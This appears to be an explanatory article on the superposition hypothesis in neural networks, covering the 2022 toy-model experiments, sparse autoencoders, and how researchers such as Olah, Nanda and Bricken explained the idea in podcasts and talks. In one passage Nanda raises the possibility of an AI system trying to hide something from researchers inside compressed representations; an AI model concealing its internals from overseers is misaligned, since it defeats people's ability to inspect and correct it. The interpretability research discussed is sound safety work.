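# How videos and podcasts have taught superposition in neural networks

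## What superposition means and what the 2022 paper showed

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has numbers to hold them in, because the properties share those numbers in overlapping combinations. The idea comes up in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers in this field had hoped to understand networks one unit at a time, but they kept finding units that responded to several unrelated things, which superposition would explain.

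*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a long web article by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, is the standard account of superposition. Other researchers have since explained the idea in recorded walkthroughs and podcasts. Popular educators have also covered it, including the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown in an August 2024 lesson. To judge these explanations, readers need some vocabulary and a fairly exact idea of what the 2022 experiments found.

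### Vectors, neurons and directions

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. The list for one piece of input at one stage of the computation is called an activation vector, and the number of entries is the vector's dimension. In a language model, the pieces of input are tokens (words or fragments of words), so the model has one activation vector per token at each stage. A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Vectors with thousands of entries can't be pictured, but they also have lengths and angles between them.

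Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that all read from and add to one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first through attention, which moves information between tokens, and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which handles each token separately. The MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. The original transformer used ReLU as its nonlinear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one entry of the nonlinear function's output. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, since nothing in it treats one entry differently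 from any other direction.

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If one vector has length 1, the dot product is how far the other extends along its direction. A dot product of zero means the two vectors are perpendicular.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though this definition is contested. A representation is linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. For example, if "this text is French" has the direction (1, 0) and "this text is about music" has (0, 1), a French article that touches on music, with strengths 0.9 and 0.4, gives the vector (0.9, 0.4). The dot product of this vector with each direction returns that feature's strength. Only the step from features to vector has to be linear, so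 the network can still use nonlinear computation to detect that the text is French.

The directions don't have to follow the axes. If both are turned by 45 degrees, the same article becomes roughly (0.35, 0.92). The dot products with the turned directions are still 0.9 and 0.4, but now each entry of the vector depends on both features. If those entries are neurons, they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of this kind to make the point that a polysemantic neuron is not by itself a sign of superposition, since two dimensions have enough room for two features.

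A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, so a third feature's direction can't be perpendicular to both of the others. If "mentions a dog" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a text that is French at strength 0.9 and has no other features gives the vector (0.9, 0). The dot product of that vector with the dog direction is 0.54, even though the text doesn't mention a dog. This false signal is called interference, and it results from representing more features than there are dimensions.

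Elhage and colleagues thought, for two mathematical reasons, that networks might represent more features than they have dimensions, even though the features would then interfere with each other. First, high-dimensional spaces hold very many directions that are nearly perpendicular, within a fixed tolerance. Second, compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, shows that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero. Many features do seem to be sparse in this way, meaning that any given one is absent from most inputs. For example, a feature for Martin Luther King would usually be absent because few passages of text concern him.

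### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can check directly how the model packs them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is, by decree, one feature. It equals zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild the original:

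h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so h is a linear representation by construction. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature's direction in turn. The list b holds one learned offset per feature, and the ReLU then clears whatever is negative. Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

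This is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over inputs and features, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ, so the same error adds more to the total when the feature is more important.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a network that has to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features are dense, meaning nearly always active, the network represents the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. In a larger run with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the least important features also began sharing dimensions first as sparsity increased, while the most important kept their own dimensions longest. The same network trained without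 the ReLU, as a control, kept only the five most important features.

The loss explains the difference. For the version without a ReLU it comes down to two competing terms:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The left-hand term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The right-hand term is interference, and it grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In a purely linear network, interference always cancels the gain from representing extra features. The ReLU can remove some of this interference. If only one feature is active and another feature's direction points away from it, the false signal is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so it adds no error. A slightly negative offset in b can remove small positive signals as well. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, which leaves a positive false signal of about 0.31 for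 each unit of the active feature. The trained networks learn negative offsets to remove this signal, and somewhat longer directions to make up for what the offset subtracts from the true signal.

### Two features on one axis

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so h is a single number. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the first feature raises h and the second lowers it.

The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. The two dot products are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns them into (0.8, 0), so the recovery is exact. The input (0, 0.5) gives h = −0.5 and is also recovered exactly. When both features are active, as in (0.8, 0.5), they partly cancel. Then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), so the first feature comes back too small and the second is lost.

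The alternatives are to drop the ReLU or to keep only the first feature, with W = (1, 0). The table compares them. Its last row gives the average squared error when each feature is independently active with probability p and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1.

| Input | Shared axis, with ReLU | Shared axis, no ReLU | First feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0), error 0 | (0.8, −0.8), error 0.64 | (0.8, 0), error 0 |
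| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5), error 0 | (−0.5, 0.5), error 0.25 | (0, 0), error 0.25 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.3, 0), error 0.50 | (0.3, −0.3), error 0.89 | (0.8, 0), error 0.25 |
| Average error | p²/3 | 2p/3 | p/3 |

Without the ReLU, sharing is worse than dropping a feature, however sparse the features are. The ReLU removes the error on every input where only one of the two features is active, so error remains only when both are active, which is rare if the features are sparse. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, both are active on one in four hundred, and sharing produces a twentieth of the error of dropping a feature. When features are dense, dropping one is better. A network that drops the second feature can use its offset to fill in the average value instead of zero, which reduces its error to p/3 − p²/4, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Sharing then has the lower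 error only while p is below 4/7.

Shi and colleagues work through the same example with features that are either on or off, and measure how much of the variation in each feature a readout can account for. No readout without a nonlinearity can account for more than half. With the ReLU, the share approaches 1 as the features become rarer. So whether a feature counts as stored can depend on the readout.

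Elhage and colleagues also let networks find their own solution to this two-feature problem. They varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and trained ten networks for each combination. The second feature ended up absent, sharing the axis with the first, or alone on it. The borders between these states were sharp, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes in physics. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the case without offsets exactly and found one more state. When sparsity is low and both features matter, the two directions can come out nearly the same, so the network can't tell the features apart.

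### Shapes, and neurons at last

With many equally important features the trained networks produced surprisingly regular figures. The authors defined a feature's dimensionality, roughly the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature in an opposite pair has dimensionality 1/2. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 1/2, 2/3 (triangles), 3/4 (tetrahedra) and 2/5 (pentagons). In a triangle, where the three directions are 120 degrees apart, a network can recover any single active feature exactly. But Shi and colleagues point out that three equally active features cancel to zero, so no readout of any kind can distinguish that input from an empty one.

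These figures are memorable, but "Toy Models of Superposition" presents them with less confidence than its other results. It says the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of the set-up, in which every feature was independent and equally common. When some features occurred together, the network tended to place those at right angles. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other.

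None of the networks described so far contains a polysemantic neuron, because the squeezed list h passes through no nonlinear function, and one can rotate all its directions together without changing the output. To get neurons, "Toy Models of Superposition" puts a ReLU on the middle layer as well, and in the more interesting version it also changes the task to outputting the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. A network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, one for the positive side and one for the negative, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features this way. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active 3% of the time, a few highly polysemantic neurons appeared, handling the less important features. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly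 polysemantic.

Unlike the earlier experiments, this one supports the claim that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. It also suggests that a small network can be thought of as a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

### What a feature is supposed to be

What counts as a feature is hardly in question in the toy model, because the experimenters chose the features themselves. Researchers studying a real network have to define the term, and Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions without committing to any.

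"Toy Models of Superposition" finds problems with two possible definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it admits "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of the features "cat" and "car" rather than a feature itself. The second, a property that humans understand, fits the usual examples but excludes anything a network might have discovered that people have not. For example, the protein-folding system AlphaFold might rely on some chemical structure that chemists do not yet recognise.

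*Toy Models of Superposition* has an odder working definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Curves qualify, because researchers keep finding neurons that detect them in vision networks above a certain size. The paper acknowledges that the definition is slightly circular. A footnote adds that it helps when the dedicated neuron has already been found somewhere, but not in the much more common case of features that researchers only suspect or see only in superposition, which are the ones the hypothesis is about. Calling one of these a feature means predicting that a larger network, which people may not have trained, would devote a neuron to it.

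"Toy Models of Superposition" advises against settling on a definition of a feature too early, citing the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos on how often research has to revise its definitions. Researchers have still not agreed on one. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors whose activity predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Their definition drops the imaginary larger network and no longer requires a feature to be a single direction.

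### How far the results reach

The toy results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main experiments before publication, although the Redwood group found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks." They expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the geometry and what they had seen during training.

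"Toy Models of Superposition" argued that its findings might apply to real networks because the toy model agrees with observation. The model predicts more polysemantic neurons as features get rarer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier closely studied by interpretability researchers, the share of polysemantic neurons does rise in the later layers, where one would expect features to be rarer. This is rather weak support, because polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, such as rotation. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others, which found that such neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and they conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

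More direct tests have to begin with features that no experimenter made up. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary MLP block of 1,024 neurons to imitate a block of 8,192 neurons from a language model designed to keep only a few of those neurons active at a time. The small block matched the large one closely, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. In that layer, at least, a small dense block can approximate a much wider sparse one, as the hypothesis requires. The result doesn't show whether commercial language models arise from anything like this compression.

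Most trained networks have no such wide original to compare with, so researchers have to estimate the features from the activation vectors alone. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

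## Researchers explain superposition in walkthroughs and podcasts, 2021 to 2023

Chris Olah gave his first podcast interview in 2021, to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He had led the interpretability team at OpenAI and had recently left for Anthropic. In the interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he could not yet refer to sparse autoencoders or to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he later co-wrote. The technical part dealt mostly with image models. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked what a feature was, Olah said that his group "most often (though not always)" meant an individual neuron. One neuron might respond to a curve, another to a change of colour, and another to Spider-Man.

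Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program, and the weights that connect them to the program's code. Once researchers know what the variables stand for, they can read the code. His example was how InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. One chain of neurons detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A final neuron responds to heads facing either way. This approach works well if each neuron stands for one thing, but the weights of a neuron that stands for several things belong to several unrelated algorithms at once, so nobody can read any of those algorithms directly from the weights.

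Such mixed neurons came up only briefly. After Olah said that the features of larger models often seem crisper and easier to understand, Wiblin was the first to suggest a cause, asking whether smaller models have too few parameters and so have to cram several concepts into the same circuit. Olah thought this was probably part of it and called the problem polysemanticity. He added that a weak model may also be unable to compute the right abstractions. The main idea behind superposition had therefore already come up in 2021, but as a defect that might disappear as models improved.

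### The same speaker two years later

By February 2023 Olah no longer treated mixed neurons as a side issue. In a recorded talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that the value of this research for AI safety would probably depend on how well researchers could deal with superposition. Ideally, he wanted them to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. They would then have to know that they had found all the relevant features, including any that activate very rarely, and superposition makes those hard to find. In 2021 he had called the size of modern models the main downside of his approach, but he was now fairly optimistic about size and "very worried about superposition".

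Olah explained superposition briefly in the talk. He described the network that researchers observe as a larger, sparser one folded down on itself, then turned to the toy model's five features in two dimensions. He said this works because sparse features rarely occur together, but he left out the ReLU, even though the toy model doesn't use superposition without it.

In the questions afterwards, Olah said that language models have much more superposition than vision models, and he gave two reasons. First, if the features a model could learn are ranked by how much each would reduce its loss, the curve is flatter for language models. A model with a steep curve does well to give its dimensions to the few features at the top, but a flat curve means that a great many features are worth having, so the model has more reason to pack them together. Second, features in language are sparser. A single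 photograph contains plenty of vertical edges, whereas Olah guessed that his own name appears perhaps once in a hundred million or a billion tokens of text. He said that language models do have some neurons with a single meaning, but that these tend to respond to very common things, such as the words "would not".

An audience member also prompted Olah to discuss definitions, and he admitted that he had no compelling definition of a feature. As in the toy-model paper, he didn't want to define it as something humans understand. He said he believed "in my heart" that a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he didn't know how to make that precise. His best illustration was the toy model. Between the two recordings, the explanation of a feature went from "usually a neuron" to "something we can't yet define", which is an unusual direction for a popular explanation.

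### Reading papers aloud

Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, explained papers more informally. He got the idea from Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who had recorded himself exploring a research article with interactive graphics and commenting as he went. Cammarata called the video "Let's Play: Building Blocks of Interpretability", after the genre in which people record themselves playing and commenting on video games.

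In a September 2023 interview with Michaël Trazzi, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described recording a walkthrough of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper he had helped write. He started one evening in a call booth at a co-working space, speaking into his laptop's microphone and drawing diagrams on the trackpad, and finished at three in the morning. He presented the three-hour recording, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, as an experiment. He promised a stream of consciousness, including which parts of the paper he considered a waste of time and which he thought did or didn't replicate, and warned that his co-authors might not agree with any of it.

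The presenter said the recording was very popular, though he was unsure of the figure he gave, 5,000 views. He recalled several people telling him that they had read the paper without making sense of it and then understood it from the walkthrough. This is encouraging, but it relies on his recollection, and the walkthrough covered a different paper from the one on superposition.

Later walkthroughs were mostly conversations, because Nanda found that he put off recording alone but would turn up to an appointment. In December 2022 he read *Toy Models of Superposition* with Jess Smith, who had worked with him on other research. In *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*, he described the recording as mostly about high-level ideas and themes, and offered a second part to cover the rest of the paper in detail. They had problems with their audio and connection, which Smith tried to fix in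 editing.

The walkthroughs depended on diagrams. When Trazzi mentioned that he listened to them at the gym, Nanda protested that looking at diagrams together was the whole reason they weren't podcasts. On podcasts, he had to explain ideas in words alone. In February 2023 he appeared on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk, where he called superposition a core problem but said they probably wouldn't talk about it much.

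Nanda briefly explained the familiar trade-off there. An MLP block with 4,000 neurons can give only 4,000 features a neuron each, and superposition makes room for more but causes "interference and messiness". He thought it plausible that a model does some of its computation in single neurons and some in mixtures of neurons, and that the two differ little except that mixtures are much harder for researchers to interpret.

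### Fifty neurons for one person

Nanda gave a much fuller explanation on The Inside View. He began with the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Information about Yudkowsky is useful to a language model, but 99.99% of the time he doesn't come up, so a neuron reserved for him would nearly always be useless. Nanda also said that models seem to store more facts than they have neurons.

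Suppose instead that 50 neurons activate for Yudkowsky, and each adds a little to the direction that represents him. Each neuron also activates for 100 other people, but a different 100 for each neuron. When the text mentions Yudkowsky, all 50 neurons add to his direction, while anyone else's direction gets a contribution only from the neurons they share with him.

Nanda meant these numbers as an illustration, and taken literally they save fewer neurons than one might expect. If each neuron helps represent 101 people and each person takes 50 neurons, then 4,000 neurons have room for 4,000 × 101 / 50 = 8,080 people, or about two per neuron. The scheme still separates people well. A mention of Yudkowsky adds 50 units to his own direction. The same neurons also add 5,000 units to other people's directions, but spread over 8,079 people, that averages about 0.6 units each. Nanda said that the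 neurons interfere destructively in everybody else's direction, which isn't quite right for this example, because the contributions don't cancel but are spread thinly across many people.

He also gave a version simple enough to follow by ear. Two neurons represent Yudkowsky and two represent the Eiffel Tower, with one neuron shared between them. When Yudkowsky comes up, both of his neurons fire, and the Yudkowsky direction gets +2. When the Eiffel Tower comes up, only the shared neuron contributes to the Yudkowsky direction, which gets +1. A later layer can use this difference to tell the two apart.

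This example shows that a model can work despite overlap, but it doesn't show the benefit of overlap because it uses three neurons for two features. With four neurons, A, B, C and D, each pair can represent a different feature. There are six pairs, so four neurons can represent six features. The table shows what each feature's direction receives if neurons are either on or off.

| Features present | Neurons on | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
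|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A, B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB and BC | A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AB and CD | A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When one feature is present, only that feature's direction reaches 2. When AB and BC are present, the absent feature AC also reaches 2. When AB and CD are present, all six features reach 2, so the model can't distinguish the two present features from the four absent ones.

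### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Nanda names two kinds of interference between features that share neurons. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and the other is absent, and the model has to register both facts. Models can handle this because the true signal is larger than the false one. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present, and it is much harder to undo.

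Sharing is useful here, as it is for the toy model's two features on one axis, because rare features seldom occur together. Suppose two features are each present independently with probability p. Exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are present with probability p². If p is 0.01, these probabilities are 0.0198 and 0.0001, so having just one feature present is 198 times as likely as having both. If p is 0.5, it is only twice as likely.

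In the interview, Nanda gave the probability of exactly one feature as 2p − p², which is the probability of at least one. The correct formula is 2p − 2p². The error hardly matters here, because at p = 0.01 the result is 0.0199 instead of 0.0198, and his argument depends only on p² shrinking faster than p.

The calculation for a pair understates how often features overlap when a neuron serves 101 people. If each person came up independently with probability 0.01, two or more would be present about 27% of the time. At the frequency Nanda gave for Yudkowsky, one in ten thousand, this would happen about once in 20,000 cases. The more features share a neuron, the rarer each has to be to keep such overlaps uncommon.

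Independence is also a strong assumption. Trazzi suggested Yudkowsky and Nanda as an example of two people who would never come up together, then realised that they just had. Nanda replied that any example he could think of would be a bad one. In real text, related people and topics tend to appear together, so their chance of simultaneous interference is higher than p².

### Storing features and computing them

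Nanda also distinguished two ways a model might use superposition. In representational superposition, the model has already computed its features and compresses them into fewer dimensions so that it can recover them later. His example was a language model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which is represented in a residual stream that often has only about a thousand dimensions. In computational superposition, the model uses shared neurons to compute new features. For example, when the token "security" follows "social", the model benefits from a further feature for "social security", because words about welfare or government become more likely.

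On AXRP he had described how far compression alone can go. He imagined placing all 50,000 tokens at equal distances around a circle, so that two numbers can represent any of them. To identify the token, the model takes the dot product with every token's direction and picks the largest. The dot product is 1 for the right token and cos(2π/N) for its neighbours on a circle of N tokens, which is only about 2π²/N² less than 1. This difference is about 0.002 with 100 tokens, 0.00002 with 1,000, and less than a hundred-millionth with 50,000.

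A model can magnify such small differences with softmax, the function that turns its scores into probabilities, but only with very large weights. Nanda found it easy to train a model on this task with 100 tokens but hard with 1,000. The method also requires exactly one token to be present, at a fixed strength. Features in the toy model are much harder to pack because they can take any value between 0 and 1, and several can be active at once.

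To deal with this kind of compression, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Nanda co-wrote, multiplies the matrix that compresses the tokens by the matrix that expands them again. It studies the product without interpreting the numbers in between. Filan asked Nanda how worrying it was to ignore this bottleneck. Nanda said he didn't really know. He guessed that most of what the bottleneck loses is noise, but he called this dangerous reasoning if a system might be trying to hide something from researchers.

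Elhage and colleagues mostly used their toy model to study representational superposition, apart from the experiment in which a small network computed absolute values. But a language model computes with its neurons, and a scheme that stores features well may not work for computation. Nanda therefore pointed to a different paper for evidence of computational superposition.

### Looking for superposition in language models

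In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for features in the neurons of real language models. Wes Gurnee proposed and led the project, and Nanda supervised most of it. The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activation vectors whether a feature is present, such as the text being in French. The probes were sparse, meaning that each could use only a limited number of neurons, k. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature. Raising k to two, five or ten shows how much the prediction improves with more neurons, and therefore how widely the model spreads the feature across them. The team did this for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

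They found that the models' early layers used small combinations of neurons to represent many features in superposition. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature of the context, and Nanda mentioned some that seem to detect French. This fits Olah's suggestion that common, important features get their own neurons while rarer ones share.

On The Inside View, Nanda said that many neurons in the early layers put words back together. The tokeniser, which cuts up text before the model sees it, splits "alpaca" into three pieces, and "blood pressure" arrives as two words. Some neurons respond to such a sequence as a whole. These features suit superposition unusually well because no two of them are active on the same token. A token that completes "blood pressure" can't also complete "social security", so the model has to deal only with alternating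 interference between them, not simultaneous interference. The paper's clearest example of superposition is therefore also close to its easiest case, and features that can occur together may behave differently.

A probe that can use every neuron may detect "social security" even if the model has no feature for the phrase. The residual stream already carries information about the current token and the previous one, so the probe can simply add "the current token is security" to "the previous token was social". It would do equally well on a nonsense pair like "social Johnson". A probe limited to a few neurons should do well only if the model uses some neurons to detect the phrase. Nanda said that they could have tested this by comparing real phrases with random pairs of words, and that the paper probably should have included the comparison but didn't.

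Even a sparse probe shows only a correlation, and Nanda had warned earlier in the interview that a model may not use what a probe finds. (In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes".) He described the obvious next experiment, which was to delete neurons until a model no longer recognised "social security" and count how many that took, but he didn't know what the result would be. He thought it rather embarrassing that this paper was basically the first real case study of superposition in language models.

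Olah hoped in 2021 that larger models would be easier to read. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that, on average, features became more concentrated in a few neurons as models grew, though different features followed different patterns. This partly supports Olah's hope, but it doesn't show that mixed neurons go away.

### The shapes, and what nobody knew

Nanda enjoyed the toy model's geometry. He described to Trazzi how a network with nine features and six dimensions may split its space into three perpendicular planes and put three features in each, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. But he would bet that most of this doesn't happen in real models, and called it "too cute by half". He did expect real models to use more superposition as features become rarer, as in the toy model. Olah seemed fonder of the shapes. He told his audience that he was motivated partly by a belief,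 "only perhaps semi-rational", that neural networks are full of beautiful structure. His examples included the toy model's polyhedra, though he noted that they came from toy models.

When Trazzi objected that the results came mostly from toy models with a few layers, Nanda replied that the model was "much toyer than that". He said that he would have expected such a simple model to teach researchers nothing, but that he had been wrong.

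Exchanges like this are the main advantage of the long format. A two-minute summary could have told listeners that superposition depends on features being sparse and that it causes interference when they overlap. Listeners to the longer conversations also learned how little the researchers knew, often because someone in the room had asked. A drawback of the format is that a wrong formula or an improvised number goes out as spoken. On The Inside View, Nanda called superposition probably the biggest frontier in the field and said that "we just don't know how superposition works". He thought he understood it much better than he had six months earlier, and hoped to say the same in another six.

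## Sparse autoencoders enter the explanation, 2023 to mid-2024

Mixed neurons puzzled researchers for years before anyone had a good way to separate the features in them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning back to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and others. In 2017, Olah and others showed a neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies, and suggested that neurons might be the wrong unit for understanding a network, but left open what the right unit was.

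Tom McGrath, who had solved the two-feature toy model exactly, had left DeepMind by 2024 and co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company. On Nathan Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that the field had been "somewhat stuck" before sparse autoencoders. He said that knowing a network spreads its concepts over many neurons doesn't help much if you have no way to find those concepts. According to McGrath, Olah's group at Anthropic eventually worked up the courage to train "a really wide MLP", which they called a sparse autoencoder, and it worked.

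Anthropic published this work on 4 October 2023, the month after Nanda's interview on The Inside View. In later talks and podcasts, speakers could present superposition together with a tool for undoing it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The toy model squeezes a long list of features into a short vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes the other way. It takes an activation vector x from a network that has already been trained, expands it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this version:

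fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The first line is the encoder. For each entry of the long list, it takes the dot product of x with a learned vector wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ, and replaces negative results with zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each learned direction dᵢ by its strength fᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector c. Each dᵢ has as many entries as x, so on a layer of 512 neurons, each learned direction is a pattern across all 512. The toy model used the same directions for writing and reading, but an SAE learns wᵢ and dᵢ separately, which gives it some freedom to correct for interference.

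Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large set of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active directions, and λ sets how much it counts. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. Without it, an SAE could halve every strength, double the length of every direction and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

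The penalty is needed because a vector can usually be built from the available directions in many ways. In the example from the start of this account, "French" is at (1, 0), "about music" is at (0, 1) and "mentions a dog" is at (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could come from a text that mentions a dog, at strength 1, or from a French text about music, at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours the dog. This is usually correct if features are sparse, because one active feature is then more common than two. If the text was actually French and about music, the SAE gets it wrong, because the vector is the same in both cases.

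For *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried several more powerful methods for finding sparse combinations but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle very large amounts of data. Their other reason was that a very strong method might find features that the network itself can't use. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so a network is certainly not doing it internally. An SAE is two matrices with a ReLU between them, like an MLP block, so it should be about as good as the network at recovering features.

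### From 512 neurons to 34 million directions

Bricken and colleagues started by applying sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer, about the smallest language model with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

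| | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Activation vectors | 512 neurons of the MLP block | Residual stream, halfway through the model |
| Directions per SAE | 512 to 131,072; closest study of a run with 4,096 | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| Share of directions found inactive | Varied; researchers reset inactive ones during training | 2%; 35%; 65% |

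The 2023 paper's strongest example is a direction that responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which this direction was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers removed the direction's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to the direction, and the one that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers found a very similar direction, with a correlation of 0.91, in a second transformer trained from a different random start.

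The effect on predictions is the most persuasive of these results, because SAE training does not use the model's output. If a direction only described patterns in the text, there would be no reason to expect it to change the output in a matching way. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged, however, that they had picked examples that were easy to check and had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an SAE is working.

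In Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. In a sample of ten million tokens, two thirds of the directions in the largest SAE never activated, while about 11.7 million did. One of these responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers trained the SAE on text alone. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders can't work out how many directions there were per dimension.

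The second paper applied the SAE to the residual stream, which has no neurons to separate, so the SAE had become a general method for splitting up activation vectors. The meaning of "feature" also changed. Templeton and colleagues use the word for the units of the SAE's wide layer, which the SAE produces, whereas in the toy model a feature was a property of the input that the experimenters had chosen. The two may or may not coincide in a real model, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features.

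### Trenton Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast

In March 2024 Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Bricken and Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, in an episode of more than three hours called *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Superposition came up when Patel asked why bigger models learn more from the same data. Bricken gave what he called a naive take, that a model trained on the whole internet has far too little room for what it has to predict, so it must compress, which makes its representations noisy. A bigger model, he said, can keep them cleaner.

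Patel then asked him to explain superposition for the audience. Bricken said that if the data are high-dimensional and sparse, a model will learn to pack in more features "than it has parameters". He should have said dimensions, or neurons. In the toy model, five features share two dimensions, but the network has fifteen parameters, ten in W and five in b. Adding a feature always adds parameters, so the toy model can't have more features than parameters. A listener who took him literally would think that parameters are scarce, rather than dimensions. A couple of minutes later, Patel understood him to mean that models have more parameters than they need, and Bricken explained that the claim was the opposite.

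Bricken's description of sparsity was also a little loose. He said it meant that any given data point doesn't appear very often, whereas the toy model requires each feature to be absent from most inputs. His examples came closer to the right meaning. He said there is only one Dwarkesh and only one shirt like the one Patel was wearing, then pointed to the can of Liquid Death in front of them. The world has an enormous number of such things, and hardly any of them are relevant to a given sentence.

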